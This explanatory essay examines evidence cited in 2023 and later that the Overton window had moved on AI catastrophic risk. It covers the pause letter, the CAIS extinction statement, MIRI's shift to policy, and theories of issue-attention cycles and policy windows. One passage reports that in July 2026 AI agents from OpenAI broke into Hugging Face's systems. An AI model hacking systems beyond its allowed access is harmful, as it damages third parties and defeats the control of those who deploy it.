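# Evidence cited in 2023 that the Overton window had moved on AI catastrophic risk

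## What does it mean to say that the Overton window moved on AI risk in 2023?

The Overton window is the range of policies or ideas that a politician can openly support at a given time without looking extreme. In 2023 some AI risk strategists (the researchers, advocates and funders who plan how to reduce catastrophic risk from AI) said that this window had moved on their subject. Catastrophic risk here means the risk that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, with human extinction as the extreme case. The strategists cited press coverage, opinion polls, US Senate hearings, remarks by heads of government and invitations to an international summit. Whether this evidence shows a change in politics depends on what the window is and what would count as moving it, and people who used the phrase in 2023 meant different things by it.

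### Overton's model

Joseph P. Overton, an executive at the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the mid-1990s. According to the Mackinac Center's *What is the Overton Window* (2025), he wanted to explain to possible donors how an organisation that doesn't run in elections or cast votes could still influence policy. He died in a plane crash in 2003, and his colleagues then named the concept after him.

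The model starts from a single policy question. Russell (2006), the Center's earliest published article on the idea for general readers, arranges the possible policies along an upright yardstick, with the extremes at either end. For schooling, one end is a government monopoly with no private or home schools, and the other is full parental choice. Lehman (2009), then the Center's president, recalled that Overton ranked the positions by how much the government intervenes to avoid comparison with the left-right spectrum. At any moment, only a band of neighbouring positions is safe for a politician seeking re-election. In Michigan in the 1980s, the band included small changes to home-schooling rules but not charter schools. By 2006, according to Russell, a candidate could support charter schools and still win the next election.

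A policy inside the window need not be popular, much discussed or law. Nor does discussion put a policy inside it. Americans still talk about Prohibition, mostly to make fun of it, but the Mackinac Center points out that virtually no politician would bring it back. Several rival school policies can be inside the window at once, and a politician can champion one of them without majority support or any prospect of a vote. Enactment is also an unreliable guide. In November 2009, Lehman's example of a policy outside the window was the federal health care bill, which he thought legislators feared to support because voters disliked it. Congress passed the Affordable Care Act four months later. Either the bill had been inside the window, or Congress enacted a policy outside it and accepted the electoral risk. Even the people who named the window find its edge hard to locate, and it is harder still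 for people with a stake in where it lies.

The Center's writers also expect the window to move slowly. Lehman says that politicians rarely shift it themselves and mostly react to social change that has already happened, and that lasting policies have strong social movements behind them. The Center's 2025 article gives the example of drunk driving in the United States, where Candace Lightner founded a campaign group in 1980 and the work took decades. A real shift within a few months in 2023 would therefore be unusual.

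Applied strictly, the model covers only policies, and the claim that AI could cause human extinction is not a policy. A scale of AI policies might run from no rules, through voluntary pledges by companies and a duty to share the results of safety tests, up to licences for the most powerful systems, a temporary halt to training them and an indefinite worldwide ban. The window moved in Overton's sense if a politician at the end of 2023 could champion a policy on that scale that would have looked extreme a year earlier. Much of the talk in 2023 was instead about worry over extinction. People use the term "Overton window" loosely in other fields too. The Mackinac Center has collected examples of journalists applying it to men's footwear and to the film *Cats*, and its *Lehman talks Overton* includes a complaint that people often use it incorrectly.

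### Four senses of "moved"

People used the phrase in 2023 for at least four different changes:

- **Voiced.** A scientist or executive could say in public that AI might kill everyone without meeting ridicule.
- **Covered.** News organisations reported the worry.
- **Agreed with.** People who heard the worry came to share it.
- **Acted on.** A government or company did something about the danger that it would not otherwise have done.

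*Widening Overton Window*, an online discussion thread from the days after the pause letter appeared, is an early example of the second sense. Its opening post lists articles in major outlets, an essay in *TIME*, a podcast interview, remarks by several members of Congress and a reporter's question at a White House briefing, but no policy that a politician had endorsed.

The four changes can occur in almost any combination. Coverage can be hostile or about something else. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) looked back in September and found a worldwide conversation centred on the social, political and economic risks of generative AI, most of which fall well short of catastrophe. People can also agree that AI poses a catastrophic risk without saying so. And a government can regulate AI because of fraud or job losses while dismissing the risk of extinction entirely, so even a new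 law would not by itself show that anyone had acted on that risk.

Overton's own concept is closest to the first of the four, but it covers only policies voiced by politicians. That difference mattered to people inside the movement. Leahy and Gabe write that too many of the AI safety researchers, investors and politicians they spoke to said they would like progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) to stop, but asked for something milder. These people gave the Overton window as their reason, saying that an extreme demand would lose them a hearing on the feasible ones. They had become able to voice the worry, at least in private, but still felt unable to ask for the policy that seemed to follow from it.

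### The starting point

Before 2023, many researchers avoided discussing extinction risk from AI in public, although Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* had put the argument before general readers years earlier. The reports of this silence come largely from campaigners. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that there had been a great deal of pent-up anxiety, which people kept to themselves for fear of being branded "Luddite scaremongers". Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said in The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* that even people in the field thought only a handful of colleagues were worried, when many would privately admit to worrying.

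A sizable minority of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, already worried about AI catastrophe before the events of 2023. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) surveyed them in May and June 2022, some months before ChatGPT was released. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some of the others said the comparison to nuclear war was too strong and that they would have accepted a milder wording. The survey had 327 respondents, about 5% of the researchers who qualified, and it over-represented Americans and probably Twitter users.

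The same survey gives less support to the idea that researchers did not know what their colleagues thought. Michael and his co-authors also asked respondents to guess how the field would answer. When asked whether AGI should be a significant priority for the field, 58% agreed, and the guesses divided in much the same way as the answers, so researchers seem to have known that the subject split them. The question was about AGI in general, not catastrophe, so the result does not refute Hendrycks, but it suggests that ignorance of other people's views was only part of what kept researchers quiet.

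### The events of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the pause letter, is dated 22 March. It reached the wider public on 29 March, when outlets such as Fortune (2023) reported it. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) that someone had shared the text on social media before the embargo ended, and that pranksters or people with worse motives had added false names to the list of signatories.

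The institute's letter called on all AI laboratories to publicly and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the companies did not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The institute's other requests included new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The risks it cited ranged from propaganda and the automation of jobs to nonhuman minds that might replace people and the "loss of control of our civilization", but the letter does not use the word "extinction". The institute now counts 31,810 signatures. A person could have signed out of concern about disinformation alone, and the institute conceded in its FAQs that not every signatory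 agreed with all of the letter.

Also on 29 March, *TIME* published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI. He thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt. On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, confirmed that he had left Google. In a post reproduced in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023), he wrote that he wanted to talk about the dangers without considering how this affected the company, so on this account the obstacle to speaking had been his employer rather than ridicule.

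The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May, calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Meta's leaders did not sign.

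The pause letter makes an exact demand but is vague about the danger, while the CAIS statement names an exact danger and makes no demand on anyone. This helps to explain how the heads of companies that the institute had asked to stop could sign a warning of extinction two months later. Signing did not require them to stop training larger models, and they continued to do so. Some observers doubted their motives at once. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), published the same day, raised the question of whether the statement was a marketing ploy.

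Governments followed in the autumn. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and the British government held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

### What the two texts were for

The Center for AI Safety wrote above the statement that people can find it "difficult to voice concerns about some of advanced AI’s most severe risks", and that it meant the statement to remove this obstacle and "open up discussion". It also wanted to create common knowledge, so that each worried person would know that the others were worried and that they all knew this about each other. Hendrycks told the New York Times that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders.

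People in AI were still not fully open about their fears three years later, judging by what insiders reported. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (September 2026) quoted one who complained that many executives and senior researchers still chose their words in the press to sound sensible, while expressing fear in private. Yet in the same article Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, under his own name. Staff of a leading AI company could by then say so openly, even if their superiors preferred not to.

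In September 2023, six months after the pause letter's release and with no pause in sight, Tegmark told Albergotti that his key goal had been "to legitimize this, to make people feel safe having the conversation" about whether to slow down. He said he had never expected an immediate pause and was overwhelmed by the letter's success, citing Senate hearings and politicians who suddenly felt comfortable asking questions. The Future of Life Institute had described the letter's purpose differently in the week it came out. The "central hope" in its FAQs of 31 March was that the competing companies would pause and coordinate. At the six-month mark, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, stressed in an institute statement that the letter had proposed policies and was not just a warning. An organisation can have several aims, and Tegmark may well have held his from the start. But he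 stated it after the result was known, and it is the aim by which the letter counts as a success.

Both organisations set out to move the window and then reported on whether it had moved. The institute wrote in the same FAQs, two days after the first press reports, that its letter had voiced "a huge undercurrent of concern". The Center announced in its press release of 30 May, the day it published the statement, that the signatories were establishing extinction risk as "one of the world's most important problems". Both were much better placed to know what their colleagues would now say openly than to judge how politicians would behave once the news had passed.

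Their reports of failure also need some care, since a campaign has reasons to claim both that it is working and that the problem remains urgent. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, applauded the executive order, the Bletchley summit and the European Union's AI Act, then called the most powerful systems "largely ungoverned". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed the letter but did not write it, had similarly given it some credit for a large rise in attention to AI policy around the world in his September 2023 piece, *Six months after the Pause letter, AI is still erratic*, but judged that most other things had not changed.

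## Who said the window had moved, and what did they offer as proof?

### The first claims, March 2023

Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, posted *The Overton Window widens* (2023) on 23 March, six days before the press reported the pause letter. He wrote it for people who worried about AI but feared looking strange if they said so. In about an hour of searching, with some help from friends, he had found articles in outlets such as the *New York Times*, *TIME* and Vox, remarks by Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, quotations from AI lab executives, and a poll in which 55% of Americans said AI could eventually pose an existential threat. He concluded that his readers would look less odd than they thought and added, as a "somewhat more speculative interpretation", that the Overton window was shifting.

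The list works quite well as reassurance but is weaker as evidence of change, because Wasil looked only for examples and did not compare them with any earlier period. Some of the items in *The Overton Window widens* were old. Hawking gave his warning in 2014, and Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, wrote the starkest line from an executive in a 2015 blog post, calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Other items barely concern catastrophe. Wasil noted that a CNN article on racist and sexist AI was about short-term risks, and Gates, in the passage quoted, called the problem of runaway AI "no more urgent today" than before the recent advances. Someone who co-wrote one of the listed articles welcomed the attention but pointed out that Hawking, Bostrom and Musk had been speaking out for close to a decade without changing what most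 people believed.

Hardly any of the evidence concerned politicians, the people Overton's model is about. A commenter who offered Wasil more examples was "not really aware of US policymakers" who had discussed existential risk. The closest examples he could find were an article by Representative Ted Lieu proposing an agency to regulate AI and a tweet by Senator Chris Murphy claiming that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry. Many people told Murphy that this was wrong or overblown, and he replied that his premise was right. Another commenter thought the widening of the window was itself bad, arguing that alarming news spreads more easily than good news and would hide real progress on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend.

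A week later, after the pause letter and Yudkowsky's essay in *TIME*, the participants in *Widening Overton Window* could also cite members of Congress. The opening post asked how best to use "this sudden attention". Several people expected the attention to fade. One recalled that public discussion of Covid-19 had seemed hopeful between February and April 2020, before it turned political. Another feared that legislators would pass something useless and that everyone would "just forget about it once the shock-value of GPT wears off", and expected the 2024 election to spoil any remaining debate. Someone else thought that worries about extinction, bias and privacy would merge into a general demand to slow AI down, and that Americans would split into tribes over it.

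### Summer and autumn 2023

People who doubted that extinction deserved priority also accepted that it had become a respectable topic. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, called 2023 "the year extinction risk from AI went mainstream". They published on 30 May, the day of the CAIS statement, and cited leading publications, 10 Downing Street and a White House document on AI strategy. Their concession is useful because they had no campaign of their own to advertise, although critics have some reason to make their opponents look powerful.

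In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Wasil, writing as Orpheus, described 50 to 70 meetings he had with congressional staff in May and June 2023, when he was at the Center for AI Safety. He got the meetings by emailing strangers, and doubted that any other subject would have got him so many. He came to think that the window in Washington was "extremely wide". In his view, Congress had no "cached takes" (ready-made opinions) on AI policy, and many staff seemed to want to learn. He did not know how long this would last, and thought that AI risk might become a partisan issue.

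Others in the discussion were less impressed. One remarked that offices hire staff partly for their skill at pretending to listen, and that lobbyists on many other subjects also compete for their attention. Another disagreed that the window was so wide. Wasil's own explanation gives a further reason for caution. An office with no opinion on a subject will hear almost any proposal, because nobody yet knows how many votes supporting it would lose, so its willingness to listen doesn't show that a politician could safely champion the policy.

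By September the organisers of the pause letter were citing public opinion. Tegmark told Albergotti that polls had "really changed after the letter", pointing to one in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, and predicted that safety standards and a pause would follow if politicians listened to voters. Aguirre told Axios that he was "pretty hopeful" about the coming British summit as a way to slow AI down, which the outlet called a subtle reframing of his original goal. He dismissed the voluntary commitments companies had made at the White House but hoped that American legislation would pass in 2024. Congress passed no such law that year. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had done harm. He said that, whatever attention it won, its authors had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade.

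Shortly before the summit, Wasil and Andrea Miotti of the campaign group Control AI published a plan, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), which told world leaders that they had "a fleeting window of opportunity" to prevent extinction. This window is slightly different from Overton's, because it is the period in which governments are able to act rather than the range of things politicians can safely say. They argued that experts acknowledged the risk, citing the CAIS statement and Hinton's departure from Google, and that the public wanted regulation, citing an American poll and a British one that Control AI had commissioned. They also argued that the state of the technology made action possible. AI systems were already powerful enough to alarm people but could not yet cause extinction, only a few companies could build the most advanced ones, and the expensive hardware was concentrated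 in a few places, where governments could control it. On this reasoning, cheaper hardware or stronger systems would be enough to close the window even if the public stayed worried.

They wanted one multinational institution to be the only body allowed to build the most advanced AI. Everyone else would face a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train a system, initially 10²⁴ operations, or roughly the size of ChatGPT's training run by their estimate. Companies would have to show that a system between this cap and a second, lower threshold was safe before developing it. The proposal called for most of the major AI powers to sign a treaty within twelve months of the summit, but none did.

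Unlike most others who made the claim, Miotti and Wasil also stated in advance what would count as failure. A summit would be "insufficient" if it endorsed voluntary measures and left companies to govern themselves. At an "adequate" summit, every participant would acknowledge that continued development of the most advanced AI poses an extinction risk and agree in principle to limit it.

*My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (Barnett, 2023), published on 1 November, the first day of the summit, gave nearly the opposite advice based on much the same evidence. Matthew Barnett listed Biden's executive order, the summit, the CAIS statement, a congressional hearing, media coverage and the pause letter. He argued that these disproved the assumption, common in stories about AI catastrophe, that society would ignore the danger until it was too late. Yudkowsky, for example, had written in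 2017 that there would never be a time before the end when people could openly act on AGI without fear of looking foolish.

Barnett was impressed that all this had happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had almost no economic impact. Because of the timing, he thought the new language models were the cause, rather than campaigners. If so, concern should grow as AI does, and substantial regulation would arrive without any special effort. He gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt rules with sensible tests for deception by the most powerful models. In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* he therefore urged people to make regulation well targeted, and argued against broad public campaigning. He worried more about hasty laws than about neglect. His example was the American copyright act of 1998, which made it illegal to get round copy protection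 even for uses that infringed nobody's copyright.

Miotti and Wasil expected favourable conditions to disappear soon, while Barnett expected them to improve. The events they listed could not settle this disagreement about the future, because nearly all of them fell within a single year, when AI was advancing fast and the news was fresh.

### MIRI changes its priorities

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, reorganised its work around the claim. For years it had mainly done technical alignment research and addressed technical audiences. In December 2020 it conceded that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed". In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would now probably take priority over research. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter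 than humans. If governments were not ready for that, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to stop a dangerous project, or the whole field, later.

MIRI gave several reasons for thinking that the world had become more receptive:

- Yudkowsky's essay was *TIME*'s most visited page for a week, and an interview he had given to the podcast *Bankless* in February was also better received than MIRI expected.
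- Hinton and Bengio had spoken publicly about the danger, which MIRI called "pivotal" for opinion among machine learning researchers.
- The CAIS statement had drawn signatures from laboratory heads and from hundreds of scientists and public figures.
- At a Senate forum that MIRI's chief executive attended, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking for each guest's probability of doom.

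This is the fullest case anyone made, and it consists entirely of things people read, said or signed. MIRI did not cite the executive order or the Bletchley summit, although both came before it made its case. It also measured the change against its own expectations, saying that the public and policymakers had been "more receptive" than it expected and that it "would not have predicted" the interest in the Senate. But MIRI had been exceptionally gloomy, and an organisation that expects ridicule will be surprised by ordinary curiosity even if the public would have been just as curious five years earlier. Wasil had allowed for this possibility in March 2023, when he wrote that the window was in some ways "already wider than it may seem".

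The change of priorities is a more serious signal than the list, because MIRI was moving staff and money away from the research it was known for. But hope about politics was only one reason for the change. MIRI said it had also become less confident that a technical solution would come in time, and a group that loses faith in one plan may turn to another even if it doubts that one will work. MIRI said the situation looked "a little less bleak" than a year before, but that policy efforts were still "very unlikely to save us", though likelier to do so than any other plan it knew of. Failure to win a halt would therefore not have shown that MIRI was wrong.

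One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed with the new priorities, and MIRI printed her objection in a footnote. She accepted that a push on policy could help in the short term, but thought MIRI had a greater advantage over other organisations in research. She thought governments lacked workable safety standards and solid technical arguments addressed to scientific advisers, regulators and decision-makers in the laboratories, and that these would do more than philosophical arguments for the general public. She expected more from persuading laboratories and building a scientific consensus than from "hoping for substantial regulatory success" within one to three years. Thiergart did not deny that the window had moved, but she doubted that the change would lead to new laws soon enough to justify the switch.

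Readers of the update raised other objections. One feared that if MIRI told the public that alignment was extremely hard, and apparent progress followed, MIRI and everyone else who wanted a pause would lose credibility. A defender replied that MIRI's message did not rest entirely on that point, and that policymakers could easily check the weaker claim that nobody had yet solved alignment. Another reader guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and thought it too early to give up on such work in favor of politics.

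### Too much success too soon?

The worry about credibility had already come up in 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. One writer there warned that the publicity might have succeeded too early. The writer thought AI capable of causing extinction was most likely more than ten years away. If so, by about 2028 the public would have seen benefits and ordinary harms but no catastrophe, and the politicians and scientists who had raised the alarm would look silly. The real danger might be only just beginning by then, and the same people would be harder to persuade a second time. The writer advised campaigners to admit that nobody knew the timing, to avoid gloating over a debate they could lose again within five years, and to stay on good terms with researchers who work on the present harms of AI.

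The main reply was that AI would keep improving in the meantime. Even if the decisive systems were decades away, AI in 2033 would be doing such remarkable things that nobody would think the warnings of 2023 foolish. The note's writer agreed that this was a strong counter-argument and plausibly right. A third participant was less sure, arguing that people who benefit from a technology every day and see no disaster will conclude that it is safe, however impressive it becomes. The note's writer feared a public reaction around 2028, so it is too early to tell who was right, but the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026 supports the main reply so far.

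### Verdicts after 2023

At the end of 2024, Anton Leicht, who works at the policy think tank KIRA, judged in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the policy window which opened with ChatGPT had been "too small for the ambitions thrown at it" (Leicht 2024). He reviewed the outcomes by jurisdiction. California's safety bill, SB 1047, had failed and left behind an organised opposition. Biden's executive order was in danger, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union had passed its AI Act but lost much political goodwill in the process, and the French government had turned against safety efforts. Britain was the exception, because the new Labour government had mostly kept its Conservative predecessor's commitments.

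Leicht blamed the timing. Rules against dangers that do not yet exist impose burdens immediately and bring benefits later, if at all, so few voters notice an improvement. He also reported that some advocates had lost some credibility after citing the threat of AI-designed pathogens to make the risk vivid to policymakers, because later evidence suggested that current systems added little to that danger. He doubted that the campaigns had made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely. He thought their best result was the founding of government AI safety institutes, which had met little resistance and would be able to advise when the next window opened.

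Leicht's argument depends on another window opening. He assumed that AI would grow more dangerous gradually, causing moderate harms that would alarm people in time, and admitted that his case is weaker if the danger arrives suddenly. He also conceded that advocates who saw the first window as their only chance to force the necessary regulation should, if anything, have pushed harder. This is close to the disagreement between Barnett and *Taking control*, though by then there was also a list of defeats to argue over.

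A middling event of roughly this kind came in July 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 25 July, Chris Leong wrote in *What should the EA community be doing now* (2026) that the hack had "blown the Overton Window right open". He warned that the opening would not necessarily last, noting that the one after ChatGPT's launch "certainly didn't". He offered this as an impression and listed no evidence, but his readers supplied some, much of it like Wasil's in 2023. One said the hack was the first AI development his mother had heard of. Another found Reddit users hostile to data centres but convinced that anyone who believed in the incident had fallen for marketing. The same reader mentioned an AI Kill Switch Act from Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. A bill whose title refers to shutting AI down is at least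 closer to the subject of catastrophe than the agency Lieu had been asking for in March 2023.

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, gave a more cheerful account in mid-2026. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, she recalled AI safety experts telling her three years earlier that a pause was politically all but impossible. When she pointed to favourable polls, they answered that voters did not rank the issue highly. Now, she wrote, Americans ranked AI danger above abortion and guns, and the former senator Mitt Romney had called extinction risk the most urgent national priority. She also considered it a partial pause when the White House used export controls to cut off access to Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

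Elmore compares 2023 with 2026, so her comparison can't distinguish a window that moved steadily from one that opened, closed and opened again. Leong may therefore be right about the years between, even if all of Elmore's examples hold. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a post from 2026, is closer to Leong's view, though its author runs a think tank and tells readers to discount its claims accordingly. The post credits Fable 5 with "a brief window of attention", in which policymakers were still worried about the wrong risks. Another forum writer, tlevin, thought part of the AI safety policy community had "over-indexed" on the picture of a window.

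The evidence for these statements is less varied than one might expect from the number of authors. Wasil wrote or co-wrote three of the statements. The CAIS statement appears in three lists, and several people cited their own side's work. Tegmark cited the response to his letter, MIRI cited the traffic to its co-founder's essay, and Miotti and Wasil cited their organisation's poll. Among those who claimed in 2023 or January 2024 that the window had moved, only Barnett listed a government act with legal force. The table shows what each source cited as a sign of change or of no change.

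| Source | Press and public reaction | Scientists and executives | Polls | Legislators | Governments, laws and institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akash, March 2023 | Articles in major outlets | Quotations from laboratory heads | One poll | – | – |
| *Widening Overton Window*, March 2023 | Pause letter coverage, *TIME*, a podcast, a question at the White House | – | – | Remarks by members of Congress | – |
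| Lazar and colleagues, May 2023 | Leading publications | – | – | – | Downing Street, a White House document |
| Albergotti (Tegmark), September 2023 | Public debate after the letter | – | Support for a pause | Senate hearings | – |
| Miotti and Wasil, October 2023 | – | CAIS statement, Hinton | American and British polls | – | Bletchley summit |
| Barnett, November 2023 | Media coverage | CAIS statement, pause letter | – | A hearing, expected bills | Executive order, Bletchley summit |
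| Orpheus, December 2023 | – | – | – | 50–70 meetings with staff | – |
| MIRI, January 2024 | *TIME* traffic, *Bankless* | CAIS statement, Hinton, Bengio | – | Senate forum | – |
| Leicht, December 2024 | – | – | – | Failure of SB 1047 | Executive order, AI Act, safety institutes |
| Elmore, mid-2026 | – | – | Ranking of AI against other issues | A former senator | Export controls on Claude Fable |
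| Leong, July 2026 | Impression after the Hugging Face hack | – | – | – | – |

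## How can a lasting political shift be told from a burst of attention?

The lists of evidence that Wasil, MIRI and others compiled would have looked much the same whether interest in AI risk lasted ten months or ten years. Surges of interest are common in politics, and political scientists have studied their lasting effects for several decades.

### Downs and the issue-attention cycle

Americans become alarmed about domestic problems, and then bored with them, largely regardless of whether the problems are getting worse, according to Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*. He called this the "issue-attention cycle" and divided it into five stages:

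1. The problem already exists, and is often worse than it will be later, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. Dramatic events alarm the public, which also becomes very confident that society can solve the problem soon.
3. People gradually realise that a solution would cost a great deal and demand sacrifices from large groups, some of whom benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
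4. Interest declines as people get discouraged, avoid a threatening subject or simply get bored. By then another issue is usually entering its second stage.
5. The problem enters a long "twilight realm", in which interest returns only now and then.

Downs wrote that the last stage of the cycle differs from the first because institutions and programmes created at the height of public interest "almost always persist", and because a problem that has gone through the cycle gets more attention on average than one the public has yet to discover. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, created for President Johnson's War on Poverty. It still existed in 1972, but with far less money than it would have needed to reduce poverty decisively. Congress replaced it with another agency in 1975 and abolished that one in 1981. Some of the office's programmes, such as Head Start for preschool children,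 outlived both agencies.

Downs thought that a problem was likely to go through the cycle if it had three traits. A minority suffers from it much more than most people do, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not, or is no longer, exciting in itself. Catastrophic risk from AI had the first trait in an extreme form in 2023, because nobody had yet suffered from it. It also had the second, since millions of people liked using the new systems and a few rich companies sold them. The third trait fits less well, because AI companies kept releasing systems that made news, whereas Downs observed that interest in the causes of urban riots fell once television stopped showing riots every night. If his account is right, attention to AI might fade and revive several times.

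### Kingdon's policy windows

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation of why governments take up some problems and ignore others. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises it as three "streams" that run more or less independently. In one, people come to see a situation as a problem that government should deal with. In another, experts and officials work out proposals. The third is politics, including elections, interest groups and the public mood. A policy window opens when the three meet, often with the help of a "policy entrepreneur", someone who has a proposal ready and is looking for a chance to attach it to a problem.

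Policy windows usually close quickly. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* lists reasons, based on Kingdon: the problem seems to have been fixed, people decide the effort is going nowhere, the crisis passes, an important person leaves, or no single proposal emerges. The last was a real danger in 2023, when campaigners were asking for a six-month pause, licences, a treaty and a worldwide cap on computing power, and Thiergart thought governments still lacked workable safety standards.

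Miotti and Wasil's "fleeting window of opportunity" was much closer to Kingdon's idea than to Overton's, although people in the debate often used the two interchangeably. A crisis can open Kingdon's window even for a policy that few politicians would have defended a month earlier.

According to Signé, Herweg and colleagues (2015) later divided Kingdon's window into an agenda window, from which a proposal emerges, and a decision window, in which its supporters try to get it adopted. Party numbers and vetoes matter much more in the decision window. Øvald (2024) argued that the agenda window often produces only a commitment to do something, and that different people then bargain over what to do. A Senate hearing or a summit is therefore good evidence of an open agenda window, but little evidence about the decision window.

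A dramatic event does not always open a window. Birkland (1998), also in Signé's review, found that the result depends on how clear the causes and harms are, and on whether organised groups are ready to use the event. The release of ChatGPT was an unusual case because it got enormous publicity but caused no disaster, and people disagreed about what danger it had revealed.

### What a burst can leave behind

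Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones focused on what happens to policy after the public loses interest. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), the outline for their 1993 book, drew on the twentieth-century history of eight American issues, including nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and car safety. They found long periods of slow change and short bursts of rapid change, and argued that a brief burst can affect policy for decades.

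Baumgartner and Jones start from the fact that Congress and the president can deal with only a few issues at a time. Specialists handle the rest out of public view, in small communities of officials, companies and experts. They call it a policy monopoly when one interest dominates such a community and a widely accepted idea supports that interest. Nuclear power had one while most Americans associated it with progress and technical skill. Pressure for change usually meets resistance and dies down. But if enough people start to see the subject differently, newcomers get involved, which attracts more attention and more newcomers. The newcomers may then rewrite the rules and set up new agencies. When the public loses interest, specialists take over again, but they work under the new rules and agencies.

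American crime policy is the standard example. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, tracked press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who called it the country's most important problem, and congressional hearings on it. All three were high in the late 1960s, as riots broke out in many cities. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and between 1969 and 1972 federal spending on crime and justice doubled after inflation. The three measures then stopped moving together. Most surges of attention do not lead to changes like these, and Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues warn in the same essay that getting onto the agenda doesn't guarantee major change, because opponents often weaken a reform when it comes up for decision.

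Downs had relied on his own impressions. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested his account by counting the 2,071 changes to US federal organisations that the government's official manual recorded from March 1933 to July 1982. Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade of organisational change, which fell during the peak of public concern or just after it. In areas that peaked in the middle of the period, they reported an average of 66% more activity after the peak than before it. They concluded that activity declines from its peak but does not return to its earlier level.

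The counts in their table vary more than that average suggests. Welfare peaked in the 1960s, with 28 changes in the 27 years before and 25 in the 12½ years after, so the yearly rate roughly doubled. Transportation peaked in the same decade, but its counts were 59 and 22, so its yearly rate fell by about a fifth. Peters and Hogwood also admit that a reorganisation can move offices around without changing policy. Their study is good evidence that governments keep working on a problem after the public has moved on, but weaker evidence that they work on it harder than before.

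Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs did not make clear whether the public discovers the cost of a solution before or after the government acts. If people discover it first, the surge may leave nothing behind. If the government has already set up an agency, that agency has staff, a budget and people who depend on it, and "will not automatically self-destruct" when interest declines. They found that, more often than not, a government later replaces such a body with a new one dealing with similar problems. In AI policy, California's SB 1047 faced organised opposition before it could become law, whereas Britain and the United States had set up their AI safety institutes by the time enthusiasm cooled.

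### What the two theories predict for 2023

Downs would have expected press coverage and public concern about AI to fall after the first excitement, and so would Baumgartner and Jones. A fall in coverage or concern therefore can't show which theory fits better, or that nothing had changed.

In Downs's theory, public attention falls when people see what they would have to give up to solve the problem. Voters who wanted safer AI in the spring of 2023 would learn that strict rules might delay products they enjoyed or help foreign competitors. They would then put less pressure on politicians, even though the danger remained. A few small, underfunded institutions would survive, and interest would rise briefly after accidents.

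In Baumgartner and Jones's theory, whether the shift lasts depends on what governments did while people were paying attention. If governments had moved decisions about the most powerful AI systems from the companies to a new regulator, that arrangement could last for decades without much public interest. If they had only held hearings and issued statements, the specialists and companies would carry on as before. The theory is harder to refute than Downs's because it allows for either result, but it does identify new laws, budgets and agencies as the evidence that matters.

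The theories are closer than this contrast suggests, since Downs also thought institutions would persist. He considered them a small lasting effect, while Baumgartner and Jones think they can be the most important result.

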